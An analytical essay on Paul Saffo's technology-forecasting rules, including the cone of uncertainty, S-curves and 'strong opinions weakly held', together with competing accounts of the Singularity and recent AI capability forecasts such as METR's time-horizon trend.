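# Paul Saffo's technology forecasting and his views on the Singularity

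## Who Paul Saffo is, what he means by forecasting, and what the Singularity is

Paul Saffo, born in Los Angeles in 1954, is a technology forecaster in Silicon Valley. He studies how people adopt new technologies and how their societies change as they do so. He advises companies, governments and non-profit organisations, mostly on developments three to ten years ahead. In 2007 he spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. "Singularity" is the common name for the upheaval that such machines might bring, although the writers who popularised the word define it in incompatible ways.

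### Career

Saffo studied a mix of anthropology, computer science and the history of science at Harvard, he recalled in Educom Review's *Paul Saffo Interview* (1998). He then earned law degrees at Cambridge and Stanford because he expected law to be where technology and society meet. He still thinks he was right about legal policy, but he found the ordinary work of a lawyer dull.

He then spent about two decades at the Institute for the Future, a non-profit forecasting group in Palo Alto, where he became a director. He left in 2008. Former researchers from the RAND Corporation, an American think tank with roots in military planning, founded the Institute in 1968 with a grant from the Ford Foundation, according to the Institute's *What We Do* page. They wanted to bring RAND's research methods to business and the public sector. One founder, Olaf Helmer, had invented the Delphi method, in which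 experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds, revising their answers after seeing the group's. The Institute now produces forecasts and custom research and trains people in foresight. Saffo has never put much emphasis on the formal methods. He told Educom Review that the work he and his colleagues did was at heart "systematically applied common sense".

Sources disagree about whether Saffo still teaches forecasting at Stanford. The National Academies' profile *Paul Saffo* (March 2026) and Saffo's own homepage describe him as still teaching. His fuller biography, *About Paul*, says he taught there for more than two decades, most recently as an adjunct professor in the engineering school. Stanford Law School's *Paul Saffo* also describes his teaching in the past tense, so he has probably stopped. He has also left the board of the Long Now Foundation, which promotes thinking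 on the scale of centuries, and the foundation's *Paul Saffo* page lists him as an emeritus member. He is now a fellow at the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, and co-edits a standard handbook of futures research.

Saffo was a founding faculty member of Singularity University, a teaching organisation that the inventor Ray Kurzweil co-founded, and Edge's *Paul Saffo* describes him as chair of its Future Studies and Forecasting track. His job was to teach forecasting, and he had rejected a central part of Kurzweil's view of the Singularity more than ten years before the school opened, so the post does not imply that he shares that view.

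### Forecast against prediction, forecaster against futurist

In Adler's *InfoWorld Futures Project Interview* (1997), Saffo said he was a forecaster rather than a futurist and that he did not make predictions. He described his job as mapping a "cone of uncertainty", the range of outcomes that could follow from the present, and saying what lies inside it.

Saffo argues that people who predict assume a deterministic universe, in which a plan already exists and they get an early look at it. That look would be worthless, because nobody could change the plan. Forecasters instead assume that the future is still open, so people who think through the likely outcomes can push events toward the ones they prefer. A year later, he told Educom Review that prediction is "logically impossible" because many futures are possible at any moment, and that the point of forecasting is to understand how wide the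 range of possibilities is.

Saffo's logic is weaker than his advice. If somebody knew today that a company will launch a product next spring, it would follow that the launch will happen, but not that the company has lost the power to cancel it. Few people who make predictions claim certainty, either. "There is a 70% chance that they launch" is a statement about one particular outcome, and it can be true without a deterministic universe. Saffo's distinction describes two different services an adviser can offer and gives a reason to prefer one of them, but it does not show that the other is impossible.

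Saffo makes both forecasts and predictions. In the same 1998 interview, he predicted, by his own definition of the word, that the owners of MSNBC's web news would eventually shut it down and that in fifty years much more of the world's electronics would be analog than purely digital.

Saffo's objection to the word "futurist" has changed over the years. In 1998 he objected that the word first belonged to an early twentieth-century Italian artistic movement with links to Fascism, and that the people who use it today describe what the world will be like without explaining how it will get there. In *Paul Saffo on rules for forecasting*, McGee reported from a conference for technology executives that by 2005 Saffo defined a futurist as an advocate for a particular future. He saw a forecaster as an observer who tries to put bounds on the uncertainty that events create and to set out the choices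 that might affect the result.

The two versions classify some people differently. Someone who describes a single grim outcome in detail while hoping to be wrong is a futurist by the 1998 test but hardly by the 2005 one. The later version is more useful because it comes with a working rule, which McGee recorded as "Be indifferent", meaning that a forecaster should not confuse how much he wants an outcome with how likely it is. It also raises a small puzzle, because Saffo wants forecasts to influence events but wants forecasters to stay detached from them. His answer seems to be that the forecaster lays out the possibilities and the client decides which to pursue.

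### How a forecast can help without naming an outcome

Saffo's favourite everyday example of forecasting, in the Adler interview, is choosing a mortgage. People who choose between a fixed and an adjustable rate are making a forecast about the American economy, whether or not they think of it that way.

For example, suppose the fixed loan costs 6%, the adjustable one starts at 5%, and the household could keep up its payments at any rate up to 8%. The household needs to know whether 9% is a realistic possibility. If it is, the household takes the fixed loan. It can make this decision without knowing what the rate will be in ten years.

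Suppose rates stay at 5% for the whole term. Anyone who predicted 9% was wrong. A forecaster who said "somewhere between 3% and 10%" was right, but would also have been right at 4% or 9%, and could have made the forecast even safer by widening the range. The household paid an extra percentage point every year for protection it never used, but that doesn't show it chose badly.

A forecaster's ranges can be scored fairly only if the forecaster attaches a probability to each one and makes many of them. Saffo's descriptions of his work leave out both conditions. Of a hundred ranges given with 90% confidence, about ninety should contain the true value, and if two forecasters both pass that test, the one with the narrower ranges is better. Saffo cites the weather as the classic common-sense forecast, and meteorologists are routinely scored this way because they give a chance of rain every day and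 find out the next day whether it rained. Somebody who works three to ten years ahead, on questions that seldom repeat, can be scored on far fewer forecasts. Also, when a company acts on a warning and the bad outcome never comes, the warning can look like a mistake.

Whether a forecast proves right also depends on its level of detail. Saffo told Educom Review that pundits in 1986 and 1987 expected a future full of hypertext, text with links that a reader can follow, and thought people would buy it on CD-ROMs. Hypertext did arrive within a decade, but over a global network, as the World Wide Web, which people used to order paper books, among other things. The pundits were right about hypertext but almost completely wrong about the product, the delivery and the business. Saffo called the result "a perfect inversion of the forecast" and said that this kind of surprise is normal in forecasting.

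He sensibly concluded from it that forecasters should identify where good information runs out and state clearly which parts of a forecast are uncertain. Readers can hold a forecaster to the firm parts only if the uncertain ones were marked in advance, since a forecaster who marks them afterwards can excuse any result.

### What Good, Vinge and Kurzweil meant

The oldest of the three main ideas comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever, and he guessed that it would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than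 people can, and that machine could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his sense of timing but not his argument, because no step in the argument gives a date. The philosopher David Chalmers still treats the argument as central to the subject, and in *The Singularity* he uses "singularity" to mean the intelligence explosion Good described.

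Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word "Singularity" its modern use. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) listed four ways in which intelligence greater than human might appear. Engineers might build superhuman computers. Large networks might "wake up" together with their users. People might become so closely joined to computers that the pair counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. After any of these, Vinge expected progress to speed up so much that "our old models must be discarded". He compared the change to the rise of human beings among the animals. He thought faster technology alone would not qualify, because without superhuman minds the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it could never properly absorb.

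Vinge deliberately gave dates because he knew that enthusiasts had been promising thinking machines for thirty years. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. This is a prediction in Saffo's sense, and an unusually honest one. The event did not come before 2005, and about four years remain until the end of 2030.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) based his account of the Singularity on a different claim, that the pace of progress grows exponentially in all evolutionary processes, including technology, because each stage produces better methods for building the next. When one approach reaches its limits, another replaces it. His best evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, ranked by speed per thousand dollars. Speed for a given cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every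 two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

From this Kurzweil concluded that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The arithmetic roughly works, since a steady doubling every ten years gives a little under 15,000 such years in a century, and he also expected the doubling to speed up. The claim that overall progress doubles every decade is doubtful, because progress as a whole, unlike computations per dollar, is not easy to measure, and a dated list of great breakthroughs depends a good deal on who compiles it.

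Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, defined the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Machine intelligence is a large part of his account, but his definition is based on the pace of change. In his account, growth rates stay finite. Unlike Vinge, he thought people today could make meaningful statements about life after the Singularity.

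### Yudkowsky's three schools

By 2007 people were using the word "Singularity" for all of these ideas. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that they had mashed separate ideas into "Singularity paste", and he sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a bolder one (Yudkowsky, 2007). He presented the scheme on the first morning of that year's Singularity Summit (Orban, 2007, *Liveblogging the Singularity Summit 2007*).

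| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Main advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to the amount of change ahead | Change follows smooth curves, so people can date new technologies with fair precision, AI included | Kurzweil |
| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind | Nobody can predict anything about the world after that point | Vinge |
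| Intelligence Explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still, which creates a feedback cycle | The cycle runs away and ends in superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might extend the trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what the world will be like in 2099. The strong Event Horizon claim rules this out because the forecaster would be trying to outguess a mind greater than his own. The strong Intelligence Explosion claim also rules it out, because progress would no longer follow the old trend once machines did the research.

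They also call for different evidence. Long records of cost and performance, like those Kurzweil collected, bear directly on Accelerating Change. They provide little evidence about an intelligence explosion, because people did the designing throughout the period they cover. The open question there is how many further improvements each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky's strong claim is that the average, *k*, exceeds one, as in a nuclear chain reaction. A single improvement leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + … improvements in all, counting itself. If *k* is 0.5 the total is 2, and if *k* is 0.9 it is 10, so the improvements die out. If *k* is 1.1 the total grows without limit, and the fiftieth round alone brings over a hundred times as many improvements as the first.

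In a later paper, Yudkowsky treated this as a question about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment". Those returns can differ between sources of feedback. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates the feedback from better AI software, better chip designs and more chip factories. Software has the shortest delays and new factories have the longest, so an explosion might run on software alone or might need all three.

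It is hard to think of any measurement that would help assess the strong Event Horizon claim. The claim rests on an argument from principle, which Yudkowsky illustrated with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue will move, you have to play as well as it does. This is true of the moves, but a spectator who cannot guess any of them can still expect Deep Blue to win. Being unable to predict what a greater mind will do therefore doesn't mean we can't predict the outcome.

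Saffo's distinction sorts these claims quite well. Strong Accelerating Change is prediction, with specific dates. Strong Event Horizon would make forecasting impossible, since nobody could say how wide the range of outcomes is. A forecaster can include an intelligence explosion as one possible outcome, whose likelihood depends on *k*. Saffo disputes even the core claim of Accelerating Change. "The simple fact is the rate of change is not increasing", he told Adler in 1997. He thought that people adopt any given technology as slowly as ever, and that life feels faster because more technologies are changing at once.

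## How Saffo maps uncertainty and judges the pace of change

Saffo gave the fullest account of his method in "Six Rules for Effective Forecasting", which Harvard Business Review published in July 2007. As the Long Now Foundation lists them, the rules are to define a cone of uncertainty, look for the S-curve, embrace the things that don't fit, hold strong opinions weakly, look back twice as far as you look forward, and know when not to make a forecast. Saffo repeated most of them in talks and added more specific points, which are easier to test. Recent progress in AI is a hard test of his method because it has been fast and many people made forecasts about it with specific dates.

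### The cone and its wild cards

A cone of uncertainty starts from some event and widens with time because, as Saffo (2008) explained in *Embracing Uncertainty*, the next decade holds more surprises than next week. The design researcher Nova, in *Paul Saffo's tools and hints about forecast*, describes how to draw one. The forecaster draws a wide cone first, to avoid ruling out a possibility before thinking about it, and fills the inside with ordinary influences such as rival technologies and customers' tastes. Wild cards, which are improbable events with large effects, such as a war, go at the edge. They help the forecaster tell the highly improbable from the impossible. Saffo also likes them because people can raise a strange idea without ridicule if they call it a wild card.

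Forecasts about AI in mathematics show how hard it is to place the edge of the cone of uncertainty. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a million dollars each. Their median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who expected such results soon, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

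A planner could have treated Schmidt's forecast as a wild card and asked what to do if it came true, without believing it. But there are far too many improbable events to prepare for them all, and Saffo gives no test for choosing among them. Estimating their probabilities helps, since a one-in-a-million chance usually doesn't justify preparation. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%, which looks poor in hindsight but is high enough to justify some preparation.

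*Paul Saffo on Forecasting Innovation in Silicon Valley*, SKMurphy's account of an August 2007 talk, contains another complaint about the cone. Saffo's cones seem to open around one trend, or one trend giving way to another, whereas big changes often come from several trends at once. Naval gunnery improved 175-fold in six years because longer guns, better sights and a gear that compensated for the ship's roll were combined. Todd looked at AI in roughly this way in March 2025, when he described four separate sources of progress: initial training, reinforcement learning, more computing time per answer, and better software around the model. He argued that all four would keep working through 2028, and so far they have.

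### S-curves and their ceilings

Saffo expects a new technology to follow an S-curve, with a slow start, a burst of growth and then a levelling off. In *Top 10 Paul Saffo Insights*, the innovation consultant Kelley (2009) recorded his advice to study the flat part at the start, because most people look only at the bend. The flat part lasts longer than most people imagine, so a forecaster is "always safer betting that events will unfold slowly", in a line Nova quotes from the article. Once growth takes off, people instead underestimate its speed.

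According to SKMurphy, Saffo said that a new technology surprises the public once, when it finally works, and technologists twice. Technologists expect success too early, give up just before it comes, and then underestimate how far the technology will spread. At a conference the next year, Saffo mentioned people who fail to see the end of rapid growth coming (Cannon, 2008, *Convergence 08 Paul Saffo Keynote*).

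The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic function. For a quantity that starts at 1, it is

x(t) = L / (1 + (L − 1)e^(−kt))

where L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate and t is time. While x is small compared with L, it grows almost exactly like e^(kt), which has no ceiling. With k = 1 the values are:

| Time | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.71 | 2.72 |
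| 2 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 60 | 129 | 148 |
| 10 | 100 | 957 | 22,026 |

At time 2 the two S-curves differ by about 6%, which is less than the error in most measurements of technology. At time 5 one is more than twice the other. Someone with data only from the early period can't tell which curve the technology is following, or whether there is a ceiling.

Saffo uses "inflection point" for the moment when growth seems to explode. In mathematics, the inflection point of a logistic curve is halfway to the ceiling, where growth is fastest and begins to slow. The moment Saffo describes has no exact location, because early growth is nearly exponential and an exponential curve has the same shape everywhere. The bend that people see on a chart moves when somebody changes the scale of the axis.

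Saffo's article also mistakenly refers to "the S-curve shape of a power law", a phrase that MBA Depot reproduces. In a growing power law, x is proportional to t^a for some fixed a, so it never levels off as an S-curve does. If a is 2, for example, x quadruples every time t doubles. Saffo adds in the same passage that growth may end by "even dropping back down", which neither a growing power law nor a logistic curve can do. These errors don't affect his practical advice, but anyone who fitted a growing power law to sales data would forecast endless growth.

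His remark that S-curves are fractal, with large ones made up of smaller ones, is more useful. When one method levels off and another takes over, the large curve keeps rising, as Kurzweil argued about computing. A forecaster who sees a slowdown therefore has to work out whether the large curve has leveled off or only a small one.

### Capability and use of AI

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known capability curve in the field. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks and estimates the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, called its "50% time horizon". According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, and the model usually works several times faster than a person.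 In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling about every 3.6 months.

METR doesn't fit a logistic curve to its horizons. It has seen no slowdown, and it points out that with only the left side of the curve, small differences in the data give "wildly different asymptotes". If growth is logistic, multiplying the ceiling by ten delays the halfway point by only about 3.3 doublings, or one year at METR's pace. Two people who put the ceiling at 1,000 hours and at 10,000 hours would therefore disagree by only a year about when growth starts to slow, and today's data can't show which of them is right.

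The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. METR (2026) warned in March that its estimates could be off by a factor of two in either direction, because it had only about 230 tasks and none longer than 30 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to include uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

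Even a reliable doubling time is hard to interpret, because equal multiples of task length are not equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This matters when looking for S-curves, because a curve's shape depends on the unit. Test scores are an extreme case, since they cannot exceed 100%. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the best AI score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, so the curve must now flatten whatever happens to AI.

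Good performance on METR's tasks also doesn't carry over fully to ordinary work. The tasks are self-contained, and most have answers that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared an extrapolation of METR's trend with figures on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. The companies' figures were about 12 and 9 minutes, or 133 and 177 times shorter. The comparison exaggerates the gap if staff give the models some jobs that nobody could do, and Naam estimated the 26.7 hours from a general capability index. Still, such errors would have to be enormous to close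 a hundredfold gap.

Adoption is even slower. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI methods, products and adoption each move at their own speed, and that large economic effects will take decades. By the measure that Todd cites, people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, compared with the 4% that most forecasters had expected. They had also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

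Unlike task length, the share of work tasks cannot exceed 100%, but the forecast still depends on the actual ceiling, which nobody knows. If the share reaches 12% by the end of 2027, roughly as Todd forecast, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% passes the halfway mark in late 2032. If AI can only help with 30% of work tasks, a curve based on the same two figures passes its halfway mark of 15% in autumn 2028.

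Saffo's advice to bet on slow change worked poorly for forecasting AI capabilities. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical questions, were furthest off, along with the general public. Most forecasters expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of the year.

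AI had already taken off by 2025, and Saffo did warn that people would underestimate change after take-off, but defending him this way makes his advice very hard to refute. Any forecast that proves too high can be explained by saying the technology was still on the flat part of its curve, and any that proves too low by saying it had passed the bend. The advice helps only people who can tell in advance which part of the curve they are on. For adoption, which is what Saffo mostly studies, predictions of slow change have been much closer to the truth.

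### Failures, oddities and the twenty-year rule

Saffo looks for new S-curves in weak signals, meaning things that don't fit and good ideas that have failed. One of his favourites was a survey of people who owned a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. Two-thirds had named it and one-third took it on holiday. Another was the DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless cars in the Mojave Desert. No car finished in 2004, but five did in 2005.

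Failed technologies can matter because of what they leave behind. Nehrlich (2004) noted that when interactive television collapsed in the early 1990s, many programmers with multimedia skills lost their jobs just as the web appeared, and that Saffo doubted the web would have grown as it did without them. This explanation is plausible, and it gives forecasters specific signs to look for, such as skilled people who are suddenly available or parts that have become cheap.

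Saffo also says that it takes twenty years to become an overnight success, so he advises anyone who wants a quick win to build on a field that has been failing for twenty years. Television was invented in the 1930s and took off in the early 1950s, after a delay caused by war. The internet was almost twenty years old in 1988, when its steep growth began, according to SKMurphy's *Another Perspective on Paul Saffo's Forecasting Talk Aug 28*.

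These examples are weak evidence because Saffo chose the starting dates after he knew the ending. If the starting date is the invention of the World Wide Web in 1989, the take-off came within about five years. AI has several possible starting dates. Good was writing about artificial neural circuitry in 1965, researchers popularised the standard way of training neural networks in 1986, and Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017. If ChatGPT's release in 2022 counts as the take-off, the wait was 57, 36 or 5 years. The length of the rule has changed too. The list in Saffo's *Interviews* includes a 1992 piece called "Paul Saffo and the 30 Year Rule". Riptide's *Paul Saffo, at The Institute For The Future* describes that version: the first decade brings a technology out of the laboratory to an audience that isn't ready, the second brings more awareness and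 more failures, and the third makes a successful technology commonplace. The two numbers may measure different things, since a technology becomes commonplace after it takes off, but a rule whose start and end can both be moved can fit almost any history.

Researchers could test the rule if they fixed the dates in advance. They might measure the time from the first working prototype to the point when a tenth of households own the product, and include the technologies that never got that far. If most waits fell between fifteen and twenty-five years, the rule would be a real regularity. The failures are important because some technologies, such as flying cars, have disappointed people for far longer than twenty years, and Saffo's advice to look for fields with a long record of failure is only good if such fields succeed more often than younger ones.

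The best defence of the rule is that it was never meant to be exact. Digital Tonto defends a similar thirty-year rule as a rule of thumb, arguing that new technologies take decades to matter, whichever date one starts from. The rule is useful because people who see a working demonstration tend to assume that the product is close, when it still has to get cheaper and more reliable and people have to learn to use it. In his most quoted line, "Never mistake a clear view for a short distance", Saffo warns against the same mistake, and his warning is useful without a specific number of years.

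Saffo made this mistake himself, correctly seeing where the technology was going but expecting it too soon. In 2008 he described the 2005 desert race as an inflection point and expected robots to take off by the end of the decade. That did not happen on the roads, and companies began carrying the public in cars with nobody at the wheel only around 2020, about fifteen years after the race.

### Looking back, staying indifferent and declining to forecast

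Saffo's rule is to look back twice as far as you look forward. In the article, he tells forecasters to look far enough into the past to find turning points, because the recent past alone is a poor guide. McGee took a stricter version from the 2005 talk, in which the amount of change in the last ten years indicates how much to expect in the next five.

For exponential growth, the strict form of the rule holds at only one rate. If a growing quantity is 1 today and multiplies by y every five years, it gained 1 − 1/y² over the last ten years and will gain y − 1 over the next five. These gains are equal only when y is about 1.62, or growth of roughly 10% a year. At faster rates, the rule underestimates future change. METR's horizons grow about tenfold a year, so they gained at most 27 hours over the last two years and would gain about 245 over the next year if the trend held.

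Todd's errors show how the loose form can also go wrong. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. A forecaster using Saffo's rule to look eighteen months ahead would have looked back three years and mixed the two trends in much the same way. Noticing the speed-up was useful, but averaging the two trends would have made the forecast too low.

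Good evidence supports looking back in general. Green and Graefe reviewed 150 experimental comparisons of forecasting methods, and all of them favoured conservative forecasts. They call a forecast conservative if it is consistent with everything known about the past and present, which isn't the same as expecting little change. When a fast trend is well established, the conservative forecast may be that it continues.

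In 2008 Saffo repeated his rule to be indifferent, using the example of Christian end-time enthusiasts, who he said had been wrong for 2,000 years. In Todd's review, the leaders of AI companies were the main group that expected too much, as their incentives would suggest. But they were only slightly too optimistic, and anyone who assumed that their six-month promises would take between six and eighteen months would have done well. The superforecasters did much worse, even though they had much less at stake. Indifference removes one source of error, but in this case knowing the technology mattered more, and it would have been a mistake to ignore the company leaders because they were biased.

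The last rule is to know when not to forecast. Kelley recorded Saffo's view that uncertainty is sometimes so great that nobody should try. This fits poorly with Saffo's mortgage example, in which people can't avoid making a forecast. A company that waits for a clearer picture has in effect bet that waiting will do little harm. The rule makes more sense as a limit on precision. When there is little evidence, the forecaster keeps the cone wide and doesn't name a date. METR did something similar in May 2026, when its tasks had become too easy to distinguish the best models from each other. It added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and by November it had built harder tasks.

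## How "strong opinions, weakly held" works and where it fails

In July 2008, a year after the *Harvard Business Review* article, Saffo (2008) explained in *Strong Opinions weakly held* how he uses the fourth of his six rules. Nobody has complete information about the future, so instead of collecting data until he feels ready, he forces himself to make a tentative forecast from what he already knows. He then systematically looks for weaknesses in it and uses them to decide what information to seek next. He makes a new forecast from what he learns and tests it the same way. After a few rounds, he says, this "sequence of lousy forecasts" leads to a useful one surprisingly quickly.

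The strong opinion is the first guess, which Saffo lets his intuition supply. To hold it weakly, the forecaster has to look for information that doesn't fit, not just be willing to change their mind if somebody objects.

An early guess helps because it shows which facts matter. Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake* gives an example from research by the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues. An army captain was trying to work out why two helicopters had collided during a night exercise. He suspected the pilots' night-vision goggles, then bad weather, but the helicopters had been flying below the clouds. One of them had a load hanging from a sling, so he guessed that it couldn't slow down in time. That guess made it seem odd that the least agile helicopter was at the back of the formation, because it should have been at the front. When he asked why, he found that the wind had shifted and the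 crews had switched to a route with a U-turn, which they had never rehearsed.

The captain had an advantage over a forecaster, because the accident had already happened and the facts were there to find. Saffo doesn't say when a forecaster should stop, or how badly a forecast has to fail before the forecaster drops it. He says the aim is to identify the full range of possible outcomes, but his procedure produces one opinion at a time. A forecaster could get a range by keeping the discarded forecasts. Those that look unlikely but still possible help show how wide the cone of uncertainty should be.

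### Where the phrase came from

Saffo dates his use of the phrase to the mid-1980s. It was in print by 1998, in the title of an Educom Review interview in which he called it his "personal motto". Many people know it from a 2006 blog post by Bob Sutton, a management professor at Stanford. A Little Ludwig Goes Long Way's *Strong Opinions, Weakly Held* (2006) quotes the post, in which Sutton says he heard the advice from Bob Johansen of the Institute for the Future, who described it as something people there tell others. Some writers therefore credit Johansen, including the programmer Benjamin Pollack in bitquabit's *genuine opinions thoughtfully presented*.

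Roberto (2017), in *strong opinions weakly held*, quotes Sutton's own statement that he understood Saffo had developed the advice first. This doesn't settle who coined the phrase, because Sutton was passing on what he had heard and Saffo was recalling events from more than twenty years earlier.

Johansen also gave Sutton a reason, missing from Saffo's essay, for the rule. He said people with weak opinions don't bother to work out the best arguments for them or to test them, while people who are too attached to an opinion can't see the evidence against it.

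### Combining weak evidence

In the 2007 article, Saffo warned against relying on one strong-looking piece of evidence, because forecasters overrate it when it supports what they already believe. Nova quotes his view that "lots of interlocking weak information" is far more trustworthy than one or two strong items.

A simple calculation, which is not Saffo's own, shows when he is right. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance, the odds are 1 to 9. A signal doubles those odds if it is twice as likely to appear when the event is coming as when it isn't.

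| Evidence | New odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent signals, each doubling the odds | 32 to 9 | 78% |
| One signal that multiplies the odds by ten | 10 to 9 | 53% |
| Five signals from a single source, which count once | 2 to 9 | 18% |

The five independent signals raise the probability more than the single strong one because their effects multiply. They are also safer to rely on. If one proves false, the probability falls from 78% to 64%, whereas losing the single strong signal returns it to 10%. But a single signal strong enough to multiply the odds by a hundred would raise the probability further than the five do, to 92%.

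The most worrying case is when several signals come from a single source and a forecaster counts them as separate evidence. Five articles about a coming product, for example, might all repeat the same press release. Looking for "interlocking" signals, to use Saffo's word, makes this mistake easier because signals from one source fit together very well. Forecasters also have to count the signals that point the other way, which someone collecting oddities in the hope of finding the next S-curve can easily overlook. Two contrary signals that each halve the odds would lower a 78% probability to 47%.

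### Letting go of an opinion

Cedric Chin, who writes Commoncog, tried to use Saffo's rule at work between 2013 and 2016 and gave up. In *'Strong Opinions, Weakly Held' Doesn't Work That Well*, he argued that people find it very hard to jump from one strong opinion to another. His example is a company that decides to enter one part of the self-service checkout market. Over the next couple of months, it sees small hints that rivals are doing the same, such as a competitor's brochures in a client's office. No single hint would overturn a strong opinion, and Saffo doesn't say at what point the company should switch.

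Chin's alternative came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied forecasters in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency. Tetlock advises making a claim that people can check by a certain date and attaching a probability to it. Suppose the company is 70% confident in its market, and each hint cuts the odds by a fifth. One hint lowers its confidence to 65%, which hardly matters, but four lower it to 49% and five to 43%, so the company changes its mind gradually. Chin also suggests asking people how much they would bet on an opinion, to make them think about how confident they really are.

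Research on anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting figure, supports Chin's doubts. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. If a number from a wheel can influence people that much, their own forecast probably can too.

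Pavel Atanasov and colleagues found more direct evidence in 2020 in over 400,000 forecasts from a four-year tournament. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates. Less skilled ones tended to confirm their first judgement or to make rare, large changes, and following Saffo's rule literally would produce large changes. The finding is only a correlation, though, and people whose first forecasts are good don't need large corrections.

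Saffo's best reply is that he tells forecasters to attack their own opinions, which Tversky and Kahneman didn't ask their subjects to do. Doing so seems to help. Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues reported in 2000 that German car experts relied much less on a suggested price for a used car if they first gave reasons why it might be wrong.

Chin now largely agrees with Saffo, and in April 2026 he added a note to his essay telling readers to ignore it. He recommends committing to an opinion and stating what it leads you to expect, so that you notice when something else happens. The checkout company, for instance, might write down that it expects to meet a rival in no more than two of its next ten deals. This fills a gap in Saffo's procedure by fixing in advance what would count against the opinion.

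Chin took the idea from Klein's group, who theorize that people notice facts only through a story they have already built. The theory also explains why the rule is hard to follow. A bad clue does more damage the earlier it enters the story, although experts recover from it faster than novices. According to a reader's summary on Commoncog's forum, the group found that people who delayed forming a view did worse than experts in nearly every natural setting it studied. That doesn't show early commitment helps, because the experts also knew more. A fair test would compare people with the same experience.

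The rule also causes problems in groups. Pollack has seen brilliant developers go silent in meetings because their colleagues argue for every view so forcefully, and Michael Natkin made a similar complaint in Glowforge's *Strong Opinions Loosely Held Might be the Worst Idea in Tech*. Part of the problem is the word "strong", which, as the economist Vivalt points out, could mean high confidence, forceful delivery, precise wording or just having an opinion at all. Saffo's procedure needs an opinion precise enough to attack, but it works just as well if the speaker is quiet and only 60% sure. The simplest fix is to state one's confidence along with the opinion, which asankah supports in *Why 'Strong Opinions Weakly Held'*.

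When Saffo and Tetlock met in spring 2013, Tetlock mentioned that his forecasters had to predict whether North Korea would try to launch a multistage rocket by September. According to Tetlock's account, which Commoncog reproduces, Saffo thought this question trivial and said the more fundamental one was "How does this all turn out?"

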